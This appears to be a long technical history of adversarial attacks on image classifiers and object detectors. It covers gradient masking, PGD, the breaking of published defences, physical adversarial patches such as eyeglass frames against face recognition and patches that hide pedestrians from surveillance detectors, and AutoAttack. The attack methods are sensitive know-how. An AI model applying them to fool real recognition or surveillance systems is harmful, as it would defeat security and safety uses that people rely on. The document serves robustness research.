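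*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this kind of failure gradient masking. Its black-box attack uses a substitute network trained on the target's outputs. The fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to distilled networks but succeeded through a substitute at every distillation temperature tested.

A similar gap appeared in a network trained on fast-gradient examples with ε = 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, the direct attack succeeded on 10% of images and the substitute's examples on 39%. An attacker who can read the weights can also use the substitute's examples, so a white-box attack that succeeds less often than a black-box one must be failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

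### From average distance to a fixed budget

Switching to a fixed budget could not solve gradient masking, since a failed search inflates robust accuracy just as it inflates an average distance. But a fixed budget does make a defence's claim specific enough to test. If a defence claims 90% accuracy against any white-box attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 0.031, anyone can refute it by finding enough adversarial examples within that limit. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An average distance is little help in testing a fixed-budget claim, because it can rise when already robust images become more robust and vulnerable ones don't improve.

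A budget also gives the defender something definite to train against. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of training as

min_θ E [ max_{‖r‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + r, y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on an image x with label y. The outer minimum is reached at the weights θ that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. An attack approximately solves the inner problem, and adversarial training approximately solves the full min-max problem.

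### Projected gradient descent

For the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. At each step it computes the gradient at the current point and moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the image to the nearest permitted point. In the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range.

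Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, all in brightness levels. If the random start puts the value at 125 and the gradient is positive, the first step raises it to 127. The second raises it to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. If the gradient is negative at this new point, the third step lowers the value to 126. The fast gradient sign method can't make this correction because it computes the gradient only once.

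PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To see how much it missed, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack that relies on the loss gradient would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. The evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and it does not carry over to networks whose gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein later found that PGD sometimes fails even on networks without misleading gradients, and traced some of these failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

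### Adversarial training with PGD

Unlike the Lausanne experiments with DeepFool, Mądry and colleagues generated new adversarial examples against the current weights at every step of training.

For CIFAR-10, they trained against seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. Running 100 steps from each of 20 random starts lowered accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy under the weaker attacks thus overstated robustness by up to about ten percentage points, even though the defence was sound.

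Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every image, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues argued that this happened because a decision boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

Training against the fast gradient sign method at large budgets produced networks with no robustness to PGD. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how this can happen. A network can lower its loss on one-step adversarial examples by becoming robust, or by making its loss so sharply curved near each image that a single gradient no longer leads to a strong perturbation, and the training objective does not favour either outcome.

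They found the second outcome in an ImageNet network adversarially trained on single-step examples. At a budget of 16/256, the single-step attack raised its error rate only from 22.0% to 26.6%, while examples built on a different, undefended network raised it to 36.3%. When the attack used half its budget on a random step before computing the gradient, the error rate reached 64.8%. Two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so near the original image, following the gradient worked less well than stepping at random. This strongly supports PGD's use of a random start.

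### How uninformative gradients inflate the numbers

A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let a model's answer be correct while f(x) = 1 − x is positive, and start from x = 0. The boundary is at x = 1, and the slope of −1 points the way. Now add a small ripple:

f(x) = 1 − x + 0.02 · sin(100x)

The ripple changes the score by at most 0.02, so the boundary stays within 0.02 of its old place. But the slope at x = 0 is now +1, so DeepFool's first step goes to x = −1, away from the boundary, and the fast gradient sign method also moves the wrong way. The slope still has the right sign at about two-thirds of nearby points, so taking a small random step before computing the gradient will often fix the attack.

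Flat gradients can also make attacks fail. If a defence rounds the pixel values before classifying them, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD then stays at its random starting point, so the measured accuracy is only accuracy under random noise, while DeepFool has to divide by zero. An evaluator who doesn't check what the attack did may record either failure as robustness.

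DeepFool is also easy to defeat by preprocessing, because it stops just beyond the boundary and a slight alteration can push the image back. Experiments in *PixelDefend* (2017) fit this explanation. With feature squeezing, which simplifies an image before classification, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under DeepFool stayed at 75% for budgets of 2, 8 and 16 brightness steps, because the attack did not use the extra budget. Under the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start, accuracy with the same defence was 13% at a budget of 2 and 0% at 8 and 16.

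### The study of nine defences in 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested how common gradient masking was among the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, each within the threat model its designers had stated.

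| Defence | Dataset | Source of the masking | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | Non-differentiable step | 0% |
| Input transformations: compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | Non-differentiable steps and randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality: flags inputs by their distance to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | Non-differentiable step | 5% |
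| Stochastic activation pruning: switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend: moves the image towards more probable pixel values | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing gradients | 9% |
| Defense-GAN: replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST | Vanishing gradients | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
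| Cascade adversarial training: adds examples built on an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

The budgets differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defences. Nine papers from one conference also do not give a failure rate for the whole field. But these defences had passed peer review, and they lost most of their reported robustness.

*Non-differentiable steps.* Thermometer encoding, a defence that converts pixel values into strings of bits, turns 0.66 into 1111110000 when it uses ten levels. The output jumps at each threshold and is constant in between, so its gradient is useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues run the real defence on the forward pass but compute the gradient through a smooth function of similar shape, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. For a defence that only cleans up the image, this function can return its input unchanged.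 Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The accuracy under attack of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from a reported 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

If a model changes at random each time it runs, a gradient from one run may not apply to the next. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), which proposed random resizing and padding as a defence, reported that examples from iterative attacks transferred poorly even between four padding patterns. The strongest attack it tested used a small fixed set of patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. The paper dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation, which averages gradients over fresh random samples at every step, and reduced accuracy to zero. They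 counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients.* PixelDefend cleans an image by adjusting it one value at a time with a neural network. The gradient must pass back through this very deep computation, where it can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. When the designers attacked the whole system, the attack returned the original images unchanged. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples were hard to find, and reported 46% accuracy for a standard classifier with PixelDefend under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 9% by computing gradients as if PixelDefend returned its input unchanged.

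Some of the original papers already contained warning signs. Adversarial examples made against another model had reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding to 67%, compared with 80% under its designers' white-box attack. Other signs include a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradients do not, and an attack that fails even with an unlimited perturbation budget.

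### The guidelines of 2019

Carlini and colleagues collected such checks in guidelines that they intended to keep updating. They ask designers to state a threat model, release their code and trained models, report accuracy on unaltered images, and plot accuracy against the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey one, so no model can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues had pointed to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. No defence could have achieved that, so the attack must have been flawed.

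Another check is to double the attack's number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original search had not finished. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, but the attack on one defence needed a million.

The central demand is an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those settings on other models. Carlini and colleagues still considered DeepFool useful if applied correctly, but more error-prone than a slower gradient attack run for many steps.

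An adaptive attack cannot be reduced to a checklist. Carlini and colleagues warn that a worthless defence could satisfy every item on their own list, while some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training with PGD, do not. A defence's designers also have to attack it themselves, right after spending months trying to make it work. If they choose a poor step size or loss function, the attack fails and their defence looks stronger, so nothing prompts them to look for the mistake. Outside checks were rare, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

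Croce and Hein found in 2020 that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a reliable test that designers didn't have to tune for each defence. Adaptive attacks would still be necessary, but the field also needed a strong minimum test that anyone could run on any model.

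## The adversarial patch, 2016 to 2019: unlimited change in a small region

The attacks described so far edit the pixel values that a classifier receives. Someone who wants to fool a camera can usually change only the scene in front of it, and the printer, the lighting and the camera then distort that change, often enough to make a faint perturbation ineffective. From 2016, researchers instead tried large, visible changes that cover only a small part of the image.

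### Eyeglass frames against face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked neural networks that recognise faces. When they could edit every pixel of a face digitally, the attack always succeeded and changed each pixel by only 1.7 brightness steps on average. They found that printing and scanning altered a pixel by 22.9 steps on average, more than ten times as much as the attack did.

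They therefore confined the change to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours on the frames vary freely. To make the network mistake the wearer for person t, they looked for the colouring r that minimises

Σ J(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, and J is the loss for the label t. Using many photographs makes one design work across small changes in pose and expression. At each step the algorithm also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because real glasses move on the face.

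The other two terms deal with the camera and the printer. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine patterns that a camera would not capture. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies a pixel's distances to 30 colours that the printer can produce, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them.

Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about $0.22 a pair, to test them against two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Frames designed only to prevent recognition worked on at least 97% of photographs in five of six trials. In the sixth, they failed on every photograph until the researchers enlarged them to 10% of the image, after which they worked on 80%. Impersonation was less reliable, with four of six attempts succeeding on 88% to 100% of photographs and the other two on about 16%.

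The wearers stood indoors at a fixed distance and kept a neutral expression, so these rates apply to settings like an office entrance rather than a street. Each design also suited only one wearer.

### Expectation over transformation

The random shifts of the glasses are a simple case of a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations that the input may undergo, such as rotations, changes of lighting and camera noise, and looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

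E_{t∼T} [ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term is the log-probability of the target class ŷ after a transformation t. The second penalises visible differences between the transformed versions of the altered and original inputs. The average can't be computed exactly, so the attack estimates it by drawing new transformations at each step, computing the gradient through each one and averaging the results. The 2018 attack on randomised defences used the same averaging, but the randomness came from the defence.

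Suppose, for example, that brightening one pixel raises the target's log-probability at a rate of 3 when the object is upright but lowers it at a rate of 4 when the object is tilted. Brightening a second pixel raises it at a rate of 1 in both positions. An attack optimized only for the upright view relies mainly on the first pixel and fails when the object tilts. Averaged over both positions, the gradient is −0.5 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so an attack that uses the average darkens the first slightly and relies on the second.

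On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target, the classifier gave the altered images the target label under 96.4% of random transformations on average. The method extends to solid objects because each pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of the object's surface colours plus a constant, so gradients are easy to compute through the rendering. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues added random printing errors to the transformations, then had a turtle 3D-printed with an adversarial surface pattern. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times and correctly twice. For a baseball with the target "espresso", it gave the target label 59 times and the correct label 10 times.

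Real photographs never follow the chosen distribution exactly, so the attack depends on the simulated variation being close enough. A wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation, because the perturbation must survive more kinds of change. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists commonly used ranges, including rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and scaling between 0.25 and 1.25 times. It describes the method as data augmentation for attacks, by analogy with training a classifier on rotated and rescaled photographs so that it works on new ones.

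### The patch objective

The pattern on the turtle was subtle and was made for one object. Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be small and also varied the scene at random.

Their patch operator A(p, x, l, t) takes a patch p, applies a transformation t (a rotation and a change of size), and pastes the result over image x at location l. It replaces the pixels there instead of adding to them. Training looks for the patch

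p̂ = argmax_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where X is a set of training images, and T and L are distributions of transformations and locations. This is the patch with the highest average log-probability of the target class ŷ over random scenes, sizes, angles and places.

In one training step, the algorithm might draw a photograph of a street, a rotation of 12 degrees, a size equal to 8% of the image and a place near the top left. It pastes the patch there and runs the classifier, which gives "toaster" a probability of 0.001. A backward pass computes how fast the log-probability of "toaster" rises with each pixel value. The algorithm ignores the rates for pixels outside the patch, since the attacker controls only the patch. It propagates the other rates back through the rotation and scaling to the patch's pixels, then changes those pixels slightly in the direction that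 makes "toaster" more likely. The next step uses another photograph and another placement, while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

The logarithm makes the training concentrate on scenes where the patch still fails. If p is the target's probability, the gradient of log p with respect to the target's logit is 1 − p, while the gradient of p is p(1 − p). For the street photograph, where p is 0.001, the two gradients are 0.999 and about 0.001. Without the logarithm, the photograph would contribute almost nothing to the update.

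A pattern that exploits a detail of one photograph's background is unlikely to work in the next, so training favours patterns that work against almost any background. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what scene the patch will appear in. Brown and colleagues point out that one person could make a patch and share the file online for others to print.

### What the 2017 experiment measured

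Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the single-model attack, they trained and tested a patch on the same network. In the ensemble attack, they trained one patch on all five and averaged its success over them. In the black-box attack, they trained on four networks and tested on the fifth. A photograph of a real toaster served as a control.

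They pasted each patch at random locations on 400 test images, using a new set of 400 for each patch size. With 400 images, a measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) summarise the white-box results in *LaVAN*: a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases. The toaster photograph did much worse than the patches, so a picture of the target object is not enough. A patch may also hide the main object, but hiding a dog does not by itself make a classifier label the image "toaster", so counting only "toaster" labels as successes guards against this simpler explanation.

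A patch can also be disguised as an ordinary picture. Brown and colleagues trained one in the shape of a peace sign while keeping its colours close to a tie-dye pattern. *LaVAN* reports that this disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to reach a similar success rate.

There is less evidence that printed patches work. The photograph of a banana classified as a "toaster" shows a white-box attack, since the classifier, VGG16, was one of the five networks used to train the sticker. The paper gives no success rate over many such photographs. The sticker had some effect on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because they did not include a printability term like the one used for the eyeglass frames. The app's unknown classifier is another possible cause, and the test does not separate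 the two.

### How the threat model differs from an ℓ∞ budget

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 image covers 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, or about 5%. The attacker may set the 7,500 colour values under it to anything from 0 to 1 and must leave the other 143,028 unchanged. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change all 150,528 values, but each by no more than about 0.031, so each type of attack can produce images that the other cannot.

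The patch is the larger change in Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. If every value under it moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1, the norm of the change is about 43, compared with about 12 when every value in the image moves by 8/255.

The patch and the faint perturbation have more similar effects on a linear model. If all the weights have magnitude m, the patch can move the output by 7,500 × 0.5 × m = 3,750m, and the faint perturbation can move it by about 4,720m. A deep network may respond very differently to the two, but the calculation shows that an attacker limited to 5% of the pixels is not necessarily weak.

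### Patches for a single image

Karmon and colleagues wanted to know how small a patch could be if it did not have to survive printing or rotation. They used 42-by-42-pixel squares on 299-by-299 images, about 2% of the area, and placed them near the corners to avoid the main object. Each step on their loss raises the target class's logit and lowers that of the currently predicted class.

They first optimised each patch for one image and one location. In about a hundred trials on Inception-v3, the target became the top class 91% of the time. These trials allowed pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, so the patches could not have appeared in a photograph or image file. Moving a patch by one pixel restored the original answer with high confidence. Because the training had not used random locations, the patches depended on their exact position.

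They then drew a random image and location at every step, much as Brown and colleagues had done. With pixel values limited to the normal range, the patches made the target the top class in 74% of tests on new images. The success rate was lower because each patch had to work in many images, though it still did not have to tolerate changes in size or angle.

The patch's effect depended heavily on the target class. For most kinds of original image, the "baseball" patch gave its target an average score above 0.9, while the "volcano" patch usually stayed below 0.25. Karmon and colleagues suspect that a small patch can reproduce a local texture more easily than the overall shape of a mountain. A success rate for "toaster" is therefore a poor predictor of how well a patch of the same size would work with another target.

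### Patches found without gradients

An attacker who can see only a model's scores can still make a patch by trial and error. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) starts with a patch of randomly coloured squares at a random location. At each step it changes either the location or the colours in a square block of the patch, runs the classifier, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The changes get smaller as the search continues. Random search suits this problem because a patch's location is a whole number of pixels, which a gradient method cannot adjust smoothly.

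The results below are for the VGG-16 network on ImageNet. In the first two rows, the search optimises a new patch for each image. In the last row, a single patch has to work at random locations in unseen images.

| Goal | Patch size (share of image) | Random search | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class, one image | 20 × 20 (0.8%) | 88% | 98% for a white-box attack |
| A chosen wrong class, one image | 40 × 40 (3.2%) | 73% | 99% for a white-box attack |
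| A chosen wrong class, any image | 50 × 50 (5%) | 71% | 3% for a patch made on another network |

The limits were 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 runs of the classifier. For the easiest goal, half of the images needed no more than about 430 runs. Another version of the search reached 73% on the hardest goal.

Gradients still give the attacker an advantage, especially when the target is fixed. But if an attacker can query a model often enough, hiding its weights protects it much less than the 3% figure for transferred patches suggests. That figure comes from patches made on a single ResNet. It does not contradict Brown and colleagues' finding that patches can transfer, because they trained on four networks at once and tested a range of patch sizes.

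### Losses for object detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. YOLO v2, a widely used detector, divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. For every box it computes a position, the probability that the box contains any object (its objectness), and a probability for each of 80 classes. It then discards boxes with low scores and those that duplicate a higher-scoring box.

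To hide an object from a detector, an attack must suppress every box that would reveal it, wherever the object appears, whereas fooling a classifier only requires changing one answer. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN still recognised stop signs that other researchers had altered to fool a classifier.

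Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, replaced the classifier's loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

J(x) = max_{s,b} P(s, b, "stop sign")

where s runs over the cells and b over the boxes in each cell. Minimising the maximum makes sense because one confident box is enough for a detection. If three boxes give the sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, an attack that removes the last two has achieved nothing. The attack succeeds when the maximum falls below the detector's threshold, 25% by default. They also varied the sign's position and size during optimisation, since a sign that moves across the image falls into different cells. In preliminary experiments they reversed the goal and made stickers that the detector reported as stop signs where there were none.

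These patterns sit on the object they are meant to hide. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) instead put a patch in the corner of the image to disrupt detection everywhere else. They trained it on the detector's full loss, which covers the positions and classes of the boxes. For the targeted version, they minimised that loss against false labels that list the patch as the only object. In their tests, the patch cut Faster R-CNN's mean average precision, a standard score for how well a detector finds and labels objects, from 75.1% to about 1%.

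Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that the DPatch method never limited the patch to valid pixel values, so its patches did not correspond to real images. They also questioned DPatch's loss. In YOLO, the false description puts the only object in one cell, and that cell dominates the loss. The optimiser can therefore reduce the loss by making the detector recognise the patch, even if the detector still reports everything else.

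They instead keep the true labels and maximise the loss. Every cell that contains part of a real object then contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector misses every object. On YOLOv3, with valid pixel values and random placement, their patch reduced mean average precision from 55.4% to 13.8%, while the DPatch loss reduced it only to 39.6%. With unrestricted pixel values and the patch fixed in one corner, their loss reduced it to 0.25% and the DPatch loss to 9.2%. The two set-ups differ in placement as well as pixel range, so the difference between 9.2% and 39.6% can't be attributed to pixel range alone. The new loss reduced precision more in both set-ups, which is good evidence that the choice of loss matters.

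The effect of a patch worn on the object depends on which part of the detector's output the attacker minimises. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, pasted patches onto photographs of pedestrians and tested them on YOLO v2. With a patch of random noise, the detector still found 87% of the pedestrians it had found without one. Patches that minimised the "person" probability reduced this to 78%, patches that minimised its product with objectness to 39%, and patches that minimised objectness alone to 26%.

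Minimising the class probability tends to make the detector assign the person to another class. One patch, trained to minimise the product of class probability and objectness, came to look like a teddy bear, which is one of the detector's classes. Lowering objectness alone does not require a substitute class, so the result depends less on which classes the detector has.

### Does a patch work by being salient?

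Brown and colleagues argue that their patch works because a photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn to pick out the most salient one. The patch is far more salient to the network than any real object. They therefore predicted that an object detector should label a toaster patch as a toaster and still find the other objects.

Liu and colleagues tried the original toaster patch on Faster R-CNN, and the detector still found the other objects, as predicted. The test could not confirm the rest of the prediction because their detectors had been trained on 20 classes that did not include toasters. The prediction was about patches made for classifiers, and it has not failed for those. It does not hold for patches in general, since Lee and Kolter later showed that a patch trained on a detector's own loss can suppress objects far from the patch.

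Heatmaps seem at first to support the salience account more directly. Grad-CAM, a common method, estimates which parts of an image raise the score of a given class. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) applied it to VGG19 with patches covering 8% of the image. On average, 76% of the heatmap's intensity fell on an ordinary adversarial patch.

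They then added a term to the patch's loss that penalises heatmap intensity at the patch's location. The share fell to 7%, slightly less than an evenly spread heatmap would give, yet the patch still produced its target class 78% of the time. Only the patch had changed, so it must have caused the new answer even though it did not stand out on the heatmap. Grad-CAM can therefore miss the real cause of a network's answer, which makes the 76% weaker evidence.

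Karmon and colleagues argue more directly against the salience explanation. They took images with a patch and used gradient steps over the whole image to restore the original answer, then looked for the 42 by 42 pixel window that had changed most. That window overlapped the patch in 0.1% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the measure and the type of patch. They conclude that the network does not treat the patch as the source of its answer.

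This evidence is weaker than it looks. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so the highest figures, for patches with valid pixel values, are only about twice what chance would give. The test also measures where small changes most easily undo the error, which may not be where the error came from. If a patch activates some feature so strongly that small changes to the patch make no difference, its gradients will be small even though it determines the classifier's answer.

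A vision transformer, a newer type of network, divides the image into squares and computes how much weight each square should give every other one. This weight depends on the dot product of two vectors, called a query and a key. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes patches trained to increase these products, so that squares all over the image give more weight to the patch. This is nearly a literal version of the salience account. But it cannot be how the toaster patch worked, because the five networks in the 2017 experiment were convolutional and had no such mechanism.

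It also does not apply to every transformer. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that these attacks fail on deformable transformers, in which each query attends to only a few keys, chosen based on the query. According to Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, earlier patches had to line up exactly with the squares into which the transformer divides the image, which made them impractical in the physical world. A patch that worked simply by being more eye-catching than its surroundings should not need such alignment. Shao trained a second network to generate patches, and these work at any position.

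Heatmaps for detectors also show more than one pattern. In one example from *DOEPatch* (2023), the patch shifts the heatmap away from a person, and the detector then misses that person. In another, nearly all of the intensity falls on the patch, and the detector reports the patch as an object. *DOEPatch* states that no comprehensive explanation of adversarial patches exists.

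## AutoAttack, 2020: four attacks run as one test

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators no longer have to choose PGD's step size, number of steps and loss function for each model. The user supplies a model, a norm and a budget, and the program runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of an improved PGD, one is a successor to DeepFool called FAB, and one is a random search called Square Attack. Croce and Hein do not claim the combination is the strongest possible attack.

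### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout. Large steps keep overshooting nearby peaks of the loss, while small steps explore little of the region the perturbation budget allows. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with very large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

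Each iteration has two parts:

zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here L is the loss, η is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget and the valid pixel range. The first line is an ordinary PGD step, which gives the point z. The second moves the image three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous move, called momentum. The first iteration has no previous move, so the image goes all the way to z. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's signs.

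The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the interval in which a pixel value may vary. A step that long reaches the edge of the interval from any point inside it, so without momentum the values would only jump from edge to edge. The momentum term damps these swings. For example, a red value of 120 with a budget of 8 brightness levels may vary from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 122. If the gradient is positive, the first step of 16 takes the value to 128. If the gradient is negative there, z is 112 and the new value is 128 − 12 + 1.5 = 117.5. If the gradient then turns positive again, z is 128 and the value moves to 122.75.

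At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. It does so if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The algorithm did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that satisfy the 75% rule. If the loss repeatedly makes three small rises and then one large fall that cancels them, exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss, but the search makes no progress.

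After halving the step size, the algorithm returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps cover a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to start them from the best point found.

The checkpoints come at fractions p₁, p₂, … of the total number of iterations, rounded up to whole iterations:

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the attack explore the whole budget before it concentrates on one area. The attack keeps its initial step size at the first checkpoint only if it raised the loss in at least 17 of the 22 steps. Halving the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints would reduce it from 16 brightness levels to 0.125 by iteration 93.

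Programs still differ slightly. In adversarial-attacks-pytorch, a public library of attacks, the function for the first condition also halves the step size when exactly 75% of the steps succeeded. With 100 iterations, this can matter only at the third checkpoint, which follows an interval of 16 steps.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on four adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy on every network, often in far fewer iterations. When they allowed Auto-PGD more iterations, its exploration phase was longer, so its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

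They then ran Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD, with different step sizes and with or without momentum, on 49 published networks, using the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD gave the lowest robust accuracy on 36 of them, but PGD did much better on some of the others. On one defended network, PGD with a constant step size of 2ε reduced accuracy to 62.5%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 69.4%. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that local gradients are of little use. PGD with huge steps then works as a partly guided random search, and Auto-PGD loses this advantage when it shortens its steps.

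### Why the cross-entropy gradient can vanish

No choice of step size helps if the gradient is zero. For an image with correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where the z are logits and the p are the probabilities that the softmax computes from them. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term nearly vanishes.

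A model can become this certain just because its logits are large, as happened with defensive distillation. If the logits are 10, 8 and 3 and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.1%, which give a usable gradient. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces the second probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradients, so small gradients do not weaken it. But when the gradients round to zero, their signs are also zero and the attack does not move.

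Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 iterations of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on 1,000 images. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a large enough constant restored the gradient and gave a much lower estimate of robust accuracy, without changing any of the network's predictions.

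On the full test set, at the original scale, six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy all left the network's accuracy at 78.9%, compared with 81.3% without an attack. AutoAttack's other components reduced it to about 40%.

### The difference of logits ratio

An attack can avoid the softmax by working on the logits directly, as Carlini and Wagner's did. Their loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. For the logits 10, 8 and 3 it equals −2, and after multiplication by 100 it equals −200. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could therefore still cause numerical trouble. Their own loss divides this difference by another difference of logits:

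DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, and DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. In the example, the DLR is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 3) = −2/7, or about −0.29. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/700, the same value. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the constant cancels in both differences.

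For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It is positive only when the classifier is wrong, so raising it above 0 produces an adversarial example.

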